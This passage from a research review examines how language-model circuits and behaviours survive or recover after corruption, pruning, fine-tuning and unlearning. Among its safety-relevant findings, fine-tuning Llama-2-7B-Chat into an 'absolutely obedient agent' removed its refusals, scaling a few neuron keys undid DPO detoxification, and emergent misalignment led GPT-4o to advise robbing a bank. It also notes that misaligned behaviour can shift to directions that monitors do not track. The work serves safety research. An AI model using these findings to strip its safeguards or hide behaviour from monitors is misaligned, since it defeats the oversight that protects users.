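No rule predicts the last word of a Name Moving sentence, so the model does best by spreading its probability over many names and does worse if it copies "Rebecca". After three epochs it had nearly stopped copying. For the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", the five highest logits were 21.70 for Mary, 21.40 for Elizabeth, 21.34 for Melissa, 21.24 for Christine and 21.08 for Stephanie.

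Mary was still the top answer, but only 1.35 times as likely as Elizabeth, a name that isn't in the sentence. John was not among the top five answers, so Mary's logit was at least 0.62 higher than his. This preference disappeared with longer training, but the researchers did their detailed analysis on the three-epoch model, which had not entirely lost the behaviour.

In that model, L9H9 and the other name movers no longer copied the indirect object. Chhabra and colleagues traced the fault to the S-inhibition heads, which had previously steered the name movers away from Mark alone. These heads now attended strongly to both names and steered the name movers away from both.

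In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Chhabra and colleagues examined the heads that come before the S-inhibition heads in the circuit. The induction and previous token heads still worked as usual, but path patching showed that they and the duplicate token heads had too little effect on the S-inhibition heads' queries. The researchers thought this was why the S-inhibition heads attended to both names.

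That test may not locate the damage. An S-inhibition head computes its query at the final word, but the heads that detect the repeated name write their signal at the second "Mark". The signal can reach the S-inhibition head's keys and values there, but it can't directly reach the query, so the effect on the queries should be weak in the original model too.

### Training on the repeated name

Subject Duplication teaches the model a definite rule, to repeat the subject. After five epochs, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model assigned "Mark" about 64,000 times the probability of "Rebecca". When Wang and colleagues fully reversed the S-inhibition signal in the original model, the logit difference fell only to −3.16, so training must have done more than reverse that signal.

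The S-inhibition heads now played almost no part in the circuit. They still influenced the name movers' queries, but ablating them made no significant difference. L9H9 now raised Mark's logit and lowered Rebecca's. According to the workshop version, the name movers attended to both occurrences of "Mark" as well as to "Rebecca".

Name movers copy the names they attend to, so L9H9 could have switched from copying one name to copying the other with its copying weights largely unchanged. Some of the damage was in where the heads attend. When Chhabra and colleagues copied only the corrupted model's attention patterns into the original model, one head at a time, the largest effects came from heads in the circuit. They don't report the reverse experiment, which would copy activity from the original model into the corrupted one to see whether this repaired it.

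The negative name movers also began to suppress Mark instead of Rebecca. Chhabra and colleagues found this surprising, but copy suppression predicts it, since the name movers now promote Mark.

Chhabra and colleagues concluded that corruption alters existing heads and doesn't add new mechanisms. In at least one partial exception, L8H11, a head outside the original circuit, began to carry the subject's name to the final word. They count this as a repeat of the corrupted mechanism in another head. The evidence about the head's effect is mixed, because copying its attention pattern into the original model lowered performance, while copying its whole output raised it.

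They also patched the MLP layers and found that only the first one mattered much, as in the original model. But they judged each layer individually, so they could have missed a change spread across several of the later ones.

### Retraining on the correct sentences

Chhabra and colleagues then retrained both corrupted models on the correct sentences for as many epochs as the corruption had lasted, three for the Name Moving model and five for the Subject Duplication model.

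| Model | L9H9 | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original | copies Rebecca | steer the name movers away from Mark |
| After Name Moving | copies neither name | steer the name movers away from both names |
| After Subject Duplication | promotes Mark and lowers Rebecca | have almost no effect on the answer |
| Post-reversal | copies Rebecca, more strongly than at first | reported as restored, with few details |

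Chhabra and colleagues searched for the circuit again in each post-reversal model. The new circuits had a faithfulness of 95% after Name Moving and 96% after Subject Duplication. These percentages compare each circuit with the model it came from, not with the original circuit. Their evidence that the old circuit had returned is circuit diagrams and the behaviour of individual heads, mainly L9H9. They call the circuits similar but don't give an overlap score.

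The post-reversal circuits also contained new components, and the old mechanisms were stronger than in the original model. Fine-tuning the undamaged model on the same sentences had both effects too, so they may have nothing to do with damage and recovery.

The fairest comparison for the Name Moving model is therefore the clean model trained for three epochs with the same sentences and settings. Chhabra and colleagues had already trained that model and mapped its circuit, but they don't compare the two circuits. If both models had gained the same extra heads, the damage would have had little lasting effect on the circuit, whereas different extra heads in the post-reversal model would mean that part of the task had moved to other heads.

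### How strong the evidence for recovery is

Chhabra and colleagues emphasise that recovery took very few epochs, but this is weak evidence that the old mechanism had survived. Five epochs were enough to teach the original model the opposite rule, and five more reversed it. The model appears to learn either rule quickly, whether or not it has followed that rule before.

Comparison with a model that never had the circuit would help to settle this. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used a similar control for image classifiers by retraining a model from scratch without the examples to be forgotten. Chhabra and colleagues have no such control. For indirect object identification, a substitute that takes less compute might be an early Pythia checkpoint from before its name movers form, although that model would also be worse at language in general.

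They also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether the same extra heads would join the circuit each time. They don't say how far the weights moved, either. Retraining may have returned the weights almost to where they began, or the model may have ended up with different weights that give L9H9 the same role.

The workshop version describes recoveries after only three and five epochs of corruption at a low learning rate, so its experiments don't support its claim that models recover "no matter the extent of corruption". In Jain and colleagues' compiled models, a higher learning rate did damage that gentle retraining could not repair.

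Even so, the head-level evidence makes it more likely that retraining rebuilt the mechanism in place than that it moved or replaced it. L9H9 changed its function in the corrupted models and then regained its original one, which would be unlikely if retraining had assigned the job to heads at random. But if the parts of the circuit that copy names and detect repeats survived throughout, retraining only had to restore the signal that directs the name movers to the right name.

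### Reversing the later-year circuit

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the experiment on the later-year task. In the corrupted data, the second year came before the first, as in a war that lasted from 1713 to 1712. The score was the total probability of later years minus the total probability of earlier ones.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | about 84% |
| After three epochs on correct years | 95% |
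| After three epochs on earlier years | −97% |
| After three more epochs on correct years | 94% |

The retrained model came within a percentage point of the model trained only on correct years. Its circuit alone accounted for 88% of the effect.

In the corrupted model, most of the attention heads disappeared from the circuit. The head L8H1 remained, and it still attended to the starting year and raised that year's score in its own output. The largest change the researchers found was in the MLP layers. After the corruption, the layer 9 MLP's output favoured years before the starting year, and after retraining it favoured later years again. Other MLP layers changed in the same way.

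This is perhaps the study's clearest case of retraining rebuilding a component in place, because the researchers looked at the same MLP layer's output at every stage. A change in the MLP's inputs could still have caused the reversal, though L8H1's unchanged behaviour makes that less likely. To rule it out, the researchers would need to give the MLP identical inputs in all three models.

The evidence about L9H1 is weaker. This head dropped out of the circuit during the corruption and returned with its old behaviour after retraining. But the circuits for this task were found with EAP-IG, which leaves out heads that have little effect on the answer. L9H1 could have kept reading the starting year throughout while later layers stopped using its output. In that case, the head kept its function and retraining changed the later layers back.

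### Deleting half the neurons

Lo and colleagues studied what happens when a model's components are removed. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two compact models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, for named entity recognition, which means labelling the people, places and organisations in a text. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but they report results for 12 layers, which fits GPT-2 small.

They then looked for neurons that represent location names. A neuron here seems to be one number in a layer's output, with the embeddings counted as layer 0. Its rank depended on

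|average activation on location names − average activation on other words|

Lo and colleagues converted the ranks into a saliency score from 0 to 1, deleted the most salient half of the neurons by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the model on the original task. As a baseline, they deleted the same number of random neurons from DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of names that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and ranges from 0 to 1.

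| Model and neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Deleting DistilBERT's neurons for people's names gave a similar result. F1 on those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020, then returned to 0.947 within two epochs of retraining.

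But deleting "location" neurons from DistilBERT affected far more than locations. It reduced the score for all names almost to zero, although locations make up only about 30% of the names in the English test set. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover from losing half its neurons, which is not quite the same as relearning one removed concept.

DistilGPT2 lost much less, and within two epochs it performed better than before. Its original fine-tuning had lasted only three epochs, so it may simply have had more to learn about the task. Researchers would need to give an undamaged copy the same extra training to separate recovery from ordinary progress.

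The random baseline also fits poorly with the study's main claim. If saliency picks out the neurons that matter most for the task, deleting them should do more harm than deleting random ones, but in DistilGPT2, random deletion reduced F1 more than four times as much. Lo and colleagues interpret the randomly pruned model's slower return to its starting score as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to deleting concept neurons. But that model had more of its score to regain, and it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 compared with 0.069).

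### Whether the deleted neurons stayed off

Researchers can show that a function moved elsewhere only if they keep the pruned neurons switched off during retraining. Lo and colleagues describe setting these neurons' weights to zero once, but don't mention keeping them at zero. They write in places as if only the remaining neurons could take over the function, but they also say they tracked the concept in the pruned neurons.

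The reported figures for DistilGPT2 suggest that some deleted neurons became active again. Each layer has 768 neurons, and the percentages for layer 5 match counts of 378 salient neurons before the deletion and 559 after retraining. Deleting the 378 would leave only 390, so at least 169 of the 559 must have been among the deleted neurons. Either their weights grew back, or those positions still received signals from other layers through the residual stream.

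In the two-part model from the discussion of relearning speed, recovery depends on exactly what was deleted. If both g and c are zero, both gradients are zero too, so training can't restart either part. If only one is zero, the other gives it a gradient, and it can grow back. Similarly, a neuron with no incoming or outgoing weights will tend to stay off, while one that has lost only its incoming weights can recover. Lo and colleagues don't specify which weights they removed.

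### Where location names reappeared

Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of all salient neurons fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while layer 4's rose from 13.5% to 20.1%.

Some of this shift occurs because most of the deleted neurons were in the later layers, which left fewer neurons there. The middle column below shows each layer's calculated share of the surviving neurons, assuming that the deleted ones stayed off in DistilBERT.

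| Layer | Share of salient neurons before deletion | Share of surviving neurons | Share of salient neurons after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Layers 5 and 6 contained 16% of the surviving neurons but 25% of the salient ones after retraining. A surviving neuron in either layer was slightly more likely to be salient than one in layer 4. This suggests that the later layers were still disproportionately involved in processing location names, although few neurons were left there.

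The other two models don't clearly support an earlier shift either. In GPT-2, the concept ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers, and the last layer's share of salient neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. For DistilGPT2, the paper's two tables give different values for that share before any deletion, 26% in one and 7% in the other. The columns of one table may be swapped. If so, whichever table is wrong, deleting location neurons moved the last layer's share in the same direction as deleting random neurons.

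Saliency also has limits as a measure. It ranks neurons, so about half of them always score above 0.5, however well or badly the model represents locations. It can show where the concept is relatively strong but not how much of it has returned. A neuron may also respond to place names without helping the model label them. Researchers could test whether the newly salient neurons help the model label place names by ablating them after retraining and seeing whether F1 falls again, but Lo and colleagues don't report this test.

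### Similar concepts before and after

Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were "primed" to take over because they already represented something similar. For each neuron, they found the five words that activated it most before the deletion and the five that activated it most after retraining. They converted the words to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect meaning, and compared the average embedding of each set.

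One DistilBERT neuron in layer 5 at first responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were still among its top five words, but the other three were now "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic", which all relate to places. The researchers give this as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that represents several concepts.

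The evidence that such neurons take over is weak, though the idea is plausible. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining tended to have similar top words before and after, but in DistilGPT2 most neurons did, whether or not they had become salient. In the experiment on people's names, the average similarity after eight epochs was 0.93 in layer 0 but 0.21 in layer 4 and 0.04 in layer 6, although saliency was highest in the later layers. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

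### Altered and deleted components

Together, the two studies suggest that retraining tends to restore a component's original function if earlier training altered the component, but moves that function to other components if the original was deleted. This is partly true by definition, since a component that stays off can't regain its function. There are also two reasons to expect a real difference between the two cases.

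Altered components usually keep some useful structure. If L9H9 can still copy names and has only lost the input that guided it, the smallest change that reduces the training loss is to guide it again. Deleting a component can remove this advantage.

The second reason is that training penalises a behaviour whichever components produce it. Name Moving disrupted the backup name movers along with the regular ones, so no intact substitute was ready when retraining began. Wang and colleagues found that when only the three main name movers are deleted, the backups take over at once. Retraining after such a deletion would probably strengthen the backups and so move the function to them.

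But the studies differ in too many ways to establish the contrast on their own. Chhabra and colleagues followed attention heads in a circuit that they had tested by intervention, while Lo and colleagues ranked neurons by their activity. The tasks and the amount of damage also differed. A later paper, *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025), cites Chhabra and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits, but that finding comes from training without damage, so it isn't evidence about deletion.

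A direct test could damage the same set of heads in three copies of GPT-2 small. Researchers would corrupt the heads by training in the first copy, set their weights to zero but leave them trainable in the second, and keep their weights at zero in the third. They would then retrain all three, along with an undamaged copy, in the same way. If the first copy reuses the original heads and the second recruits others, even though both were free to use the originals, then reuse depends on whether the damage left usable structure behind.

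## Older mechanisms after training aimed at something else

In the experiments so far, researchers either trained a model on a circuit's own task or tried to damage the circuit. Developers usually have another aim, such as better answers to science questions or less abusive text, and any change to older mechanisms is a side effect. Older abilities often get worse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here too, an ability can disappear from a model's answers while the mechanism behind it survives.

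### Circuits after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez and colleagues asked whether RL preserves more of a circuit than SFT does. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for the circuit that answers chemistry questions, both before and after fine-tuning. For each question they prepared a second version with, for example, a different molecule. The search learned which heads' activity to copy from the run on the second version into the run on the original so that the model gave the second version's answer. A penalty discouraged large circuits, but the base model's circuit still contained 297 heads.

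The SFT model's overlap with this circuit (52%) is close to the overlap expected from random sets of heads, while the RL model's (68%) is well above it.

The researchers also followed both kinds of training over two epochs, in runs where the model scored high on the science questions. These percentages are higher than the overall ones, which seem to come from different runs.

| | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
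|---|---|---|
| SFT: share of base heads still in the circuit | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| RL: share of base heads still in the circuit | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| SFT: circuit's effect on the answer | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| RL: circuit's effect on the answer | 15.8 | 10.6 |

Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued RL may restore parts of a circuit that it disrupted earlier. This would be relearning without training on old data, but the evidence is weak. The rise of 2.7 percentage points amounts to eight heads, and two searches of the same model may well differ by that many. The circuit's effect on the answer also fell by a third over the same epoch.

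It is unclear which model the RL run started from. According to the paper's description of the method, RL continued from the SFT model. In that case, RL must have restored about 48 base heads (16% of 297) that had dropped out of the circuit during SFT. But the plot of the two runs shows both starting with the whole base circuit, as if RL had started from the base model and preserved more of the circuit than SFT did. If RL did continue from the SFT model, the RL model also had more training in total, and a fair comparison would give the SFT model the same amount of extra SFT.

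Neither SFT nor RL seems to have changed the most important heads more than the others. The correlation between a head's importance to the base model and how much its place in the circuit changed was −0.125 for SFT, which was not statistically significant, and 0.022 for RL.

A bigger problem is that the paper examines a chemistry circuit. The models were learning to answer science questions, so a change in that circuit could be an improvement. The paper measures the abilities at risk, such as common-sense reasoning and writing code, only with benchmarks. To link forgetting to circuits, researchers would have to find the circuit for one of these older abilities and check whether damage to it is associated with a lower score. The study also covers only one model.

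### How far the model's answers move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference between RL and SFT without looking at circuits. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on chemistry questions from the same collection, and separately on mathematics and on using software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings. When an RL model and an SFT model did equally well on the new task, the RL model usually kept more of its older abilities.

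They found that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from the base model's. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) × log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

averaged over questions x from the new task. Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two models answer identically.

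RL tends to keep this divergence small because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a short correct answer 30% of the time and a long correct answer 10% of the time. If RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of short to long correct answers the same, the model ends up giving 75% short answers and 25% long ones. SFT on long answers alone would take it to 100% long ones. Both models are always right, but the divergence of the new answers from the old, KL(π ‖ π₀), is log(1/0.4) = 0.92 for the first model and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for the second.

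Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL converges to the correct solution with the smallest value of this second divergence. They use the divergence in the opposite direction to predict forgetting, although in their small-scale tests both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

Those tests used a small network that could label digits and items of clothing. The researchers fine-tuned it to give any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure accounts for.

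| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Size of the change in the weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activity (two versions) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

In the language models, R² for the first measure was 0.71.

The advantage doesn't seem to depend on RL itself. When the researchers trained the small network with SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than it did with RL. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like RL, while one that used other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. *Retaining by Doing* reaches a similar conclusion for Llama and Qwen models, and attributes the advantage to on-policy data rather than to a penalty for moving away from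 the base model.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues found the opposite. Their RL model had the larger KL divergence but retained more, and they conclude that divergence in the answers may be a poor guide to forgetting. However, they measured divergence on the benchmarks for older abilities, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so the results don't directly conflict. If their RL run did continue from the SFT model, its divergence also includes whatever SFT had already caused. Measuring both divergences in the same models would settle the matter.

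The table also shows that the size of an internal change was a poor predictor of forgetting, so a circuit may still work after a large change or stop working after a small one.

Earlier research suggested that RL changes only a small fraction of the weights, which would leave many circuits untouched. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result to the low-precision number format that many developers use in training, which rounds small updates to zero. Models trained at higher precision performed the same, but the changes were no longer confined to a few weights.

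Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a larger divergence damages older abilities. Neither study's main experiments include retraining on the older tasks, so some of the forgetting could be easy to reverse.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used retraining to test whether forgotten knowledge was really gone. They call forgetting spurious when the model still has the knowledge but has lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

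In one study's main experiment, researchers trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To see what the model still knew, the researchers took copies of it throughout training, retrained each copy for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on questions about the other half. Accuracy was still close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and 96% for the copy from the end of training.

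This is strong evidence that the model had kept the facts. The people are invented, so retraining on some of them couldn't have taught the model another person's birthday. The test therefore avoids the main weakness of using relearning speed as evidence, which is that a model can learn quickly because it has a good starting point for learning something new. But the retraining was substantial, covering about 50,000 people, and the test doesn't show how the model retrieved the facts afterwards. The stored facts may have survived while retraining rebuilt the heads and layers that look them up.

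The researchers' account of what was lost is less clear. They interpret the first 150 steps as undoing the original question training, because those steps changed the weights in much the same directions as that training had. But both sets of questions ask for facts about people, so the model can't simply have forgotten how to answer questions. Later steps moved the bottom layers in very different directions. Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping training early left accuracy on the original people at 44% instead of 11%.

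The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found offers a more specific explanation. In their simplified model of memory, every fact has an internal key

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

where μ is a direction that all facts share, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much they have in common. Two different keys overlap by about α. As the model learns new facts, the internal state h of an old fact therefore moves at a rate of roughly

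dh/dτ = −α × δ̄

where τ is training time and δ̄ is the average of the gradients that the new facts produce. These gradients agree when the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary. Otherwise they largely cancel, and the old facts fade only gradually.

They suggest that this shared shift may be one form of what Zheng and colleagues call lost task alignment. In a transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers, the shift came mostly from changes to the weights that determine what a head writes, with little contribution from the weights that determine where it attends. The heads could therefore still attend to the right information, but their output favoured the new answers. No one has checked whether this also holds for a circuit in a pretrained language model.

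#### Tests on pretrained models

Zheng and colleagues also tested safety training in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in their test. They trained it for ten epochs on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, after which it refused none of the test requests. They then trained it for ten more epochs on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, none of them from its original safety training, and the refusal rate returned to about 99%.

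The refusals alone do not show that the original safety mechanism survived. Refusing is a simple behaviour, and the same ten examples might teach it to a model that had never had any safety training. The invented facts rule out this kind of explanation, but ruling it out for the refusals would require a comparison with such a model.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in a row. After each task, they tested it on all the earlier ones. The table shows three of the tasks. FOMC is a set of questions about finance.

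| Latest training task | C-STANCE | FOMC | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC (2nd) | 37.9% | 71.3% | |
| Code completion (4th) | 44.1% | 37.1% | |
| ScienceQA (5th) | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| NumGLUE-cm, arithmetic (6th) | 41.8% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| 20Minuten (8th) | 45.9% | 56.4% | 23.9% |

After training on science, the model got no finance questions right, but after further training on arithmetic it got 62% right without seeing another finance question. The knowledge can't have come from the arithmetic. A score of exactly zero on two different tasks suggests that the model was giving answers in the wrong form, and that training on the next task changed the form again.

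The ScienceQA score fell by more than half and didn't recover during the remaining three tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the same model ten batches of edited facts, one after another. Its accuracy on the first batch fell from nearly 100% to 21%, with hardly any recovery along the way. These losses could still be reversible, but training on other tasks didn't reverse them. A sudden collapse and a slow decline may therefore have different causes, as Palit and colleagues argue.

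### Training against toxic text

Developers also fine-tune models to stop them from producing harmful text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how this works in GPT-2 medium. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely relative to the original model. Each of their pairs contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation.

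They looked for the source of toxic text in the MLP layers. Each layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the residual stream. The key vector kᵢ determines when neuron i becomes active, the value vector vᵢ is what it then writes, and σ is a nonlinear function. Some value vectors raise the logits of insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's residual stream reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors can influence how toxic the text is.

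DPO reduced the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons became less active because many small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which moved it away from those neurons' key vectors.

Most of the earlier value vectors changed in the opposite direction from the shift. But most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron's output is slightly below zero. Multiplying the change in a value vector by this small negative output reverses it, so each inactive neuron contributes a little to the shift.

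Lee and colleagues then brought the toxicity back without retraining, by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its original level. They conclude that DPO bypasses the capability without removing it. The bypass was spread across many layers, unlike the wrappers in small counting models, which fine-tuning added in a few places. Lee and colleagues suspect DPO produces such small, scattered changes because it penalises moving far from the original model, but they didn't test this.

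The value vectors clearly survived, but the reversal is weaker evidence about the rest of the mechanism. Lee and colleagues say that larger key vectors widen the range of residual streams that activate a neuron. But multiplying a key vector by ten doesn't change the sign of its dot product with the residual stream, so it can't activate a neuron that was off. It can only make an active neuron at least ten times more active. DPO must therefore have left some of these neurons partly active, and the experiment amplified what remained. Multiplying the same key vectors by ten in the original GPT-2 would show whether this amplification increases toxicity even without DPO.

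*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect comes from quieter toxic neurons. Setting the toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The paper identifies toxic neurons slightly differently, by looking for toxic words among the ten that each value vector promotes most, so it may not cover exactly the same neurons. But the share is small enough that most of the reduction probably came from elsewhere.

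Both results can be true. A few overactive neurons may be enough to make text toxic even if they weren't the main reason the text became less toxic. Part of the old mechanism was preserved, but nobody has yet shown that all of it was.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas too, which is called emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and found that it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They found that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a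 user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

The OpenAI team compared the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity, and many have a recognisable meaning. The team trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using ordinary pretraining text, and got 2.1 million features.

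"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. It then steered the model with each feature by adding the feature's direction to the model's activity. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest corresponds to what the paper calls a toxic persona. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

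The feature must have existed before the narrow fine-tuning, since the autoencoder learned it from pretraining text and the feature already worked in the original model. Fine-tuning seems to have made an existing persona more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites other work in which separately trained misaligned models ended up with nearly the same direction, as expected if this explanation is right.

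After a model was fine-tuned on insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that a few hundred harmless examples can work even if they have nothing to do with alignment. The toxic persona feature was more active in the misaligned models than in the aligned ones, and its activity sometimes signaled misalignment before the test answers did, so it could help researchers follow a model through misalignment and recovery.

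The steering result is better evidence of what survived than the quick recovery is. Subtracting a single direction makes the misaligned model behave much better without changing any weights, so most of what it needs to behave well must still be there. Retraining may have worked by making the persona feature less active again, or by strengthening something that outweighs it. Steering can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show which heads and MLP layers made the feature more active.

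A drop in the feature's activity doesn't guarantee that the bad behaviour is gone either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two earlier attempts to suppress such features during training. In one, a penalty on the misalignment features stopped working by the second epoch because training had bypassed it. In the other, the trait reappeared along different directions. The paper's own method, which removes the directions completely, still worked after a second epoch. If a behaviour can move to new directions, researchers who monitor only the old ones could wrongly conclude that it is gone.

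### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

The same tools can describe what ordinary fine-tuning changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. He measured the cosine similarity between the model's activity before and after fine-tuning, first directly and then through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two sets of activity point in the same direction.

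| Fine-tuning task | Layer | Similarity of activity | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The activity seems almost unchanged when measured directly, but the features suggest a large change in the later layers. Chopra concludes that the direct comparison misses much of what fine-tuning does.

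Neither column is easy to interpret without a reference point. Even a similarity of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so the part of the new activity that is perpendicular to the old is 28% of its length, which could be enough to change what the model does. The feature comparison may exaggerate the change, because each feature switches on only above a threshold and a small change can switch many of them on or off. Adding random noise of the same size as the change to the original model's activity would show how much of the drop is due to this.

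The autoencoder also stayed fixed while the model changed. Chopra treats this as an advantage, because any difference must come from the model. But an autoencoder trained on the original model may describe the fine-tuned model's activity badly, particularly if fine-tuning has created features it lacks.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* studies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked reasoning, which improves reasoning but makes models worse at other things. It compares the base and fine-tuned models using a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both and can show which features they share. According to the paper, SFT reuses shared features for reasoning and suppresses features found only in the base model. The researchers then blocked training from acting on one group of features at a time. The model still learned to reason when training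 couldn't act on the base-only features, but not when it couldn't act on the shared ones. This suggests that suppressing the base-only features was an avoidable side effect of training.

### What feature comparisons leave out

A feature describes information at one layer of a model, while a circuit also includes the components that produce that information and those that use it. A comparison of features can therefore show no change even when the mechanism has moved to other components, as with the probes in the counting experiments.

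Conversely, a fixed dictionary can register a large change even though every head still has the same role. This happens if GPT-2 small's earlier layers start to represent names along slightly different directions and the weights of a name mover such as L9H9 change to match. The average similarity of thousands of features can't distinguish this from a broken circuit.

Steering shows that a feature can affect the answer, but researchers add the feature themselves at a strength they choose, so steering reveals little about how the model normally produces it. To study that, they could patch individual attention heads and MLP layers and measure how the feature's activity changes, then repeat this in the fine-tuned and retrained models. For the toxic persona, this would show whether the same components activate the feature each time misalignment appears.

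## Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning aims to cause the kind of forgetting that happens by accident in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers may want to remove private details, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen this material, called the forget set. Training such a model from scratch usually costs too much, so researchers alter the existing one and then test how much of the knowledge is left.

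A low score on the forget set doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, so a common further test is relearning.

### Three unlearning methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the model's weights to make the texts in the forget set less probable instead of more probable. The objective has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get closer to zero, so a long run can severely damage the model's general language ability. To limit this, researchers often add a loss term that trains the model on the retain set or penalises changes in its predictions on retain-set text.

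Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of the removed answers, but it eases off as they become unlikely. For an answer y to a question x, its loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Here π is the current model's probability of giving the answer, π₀ is the original model's, r is π/π₀, and β is a constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, once the answer has become 100 times less likely, the multiplier is about 0.02 and training barely lowers the probability further.

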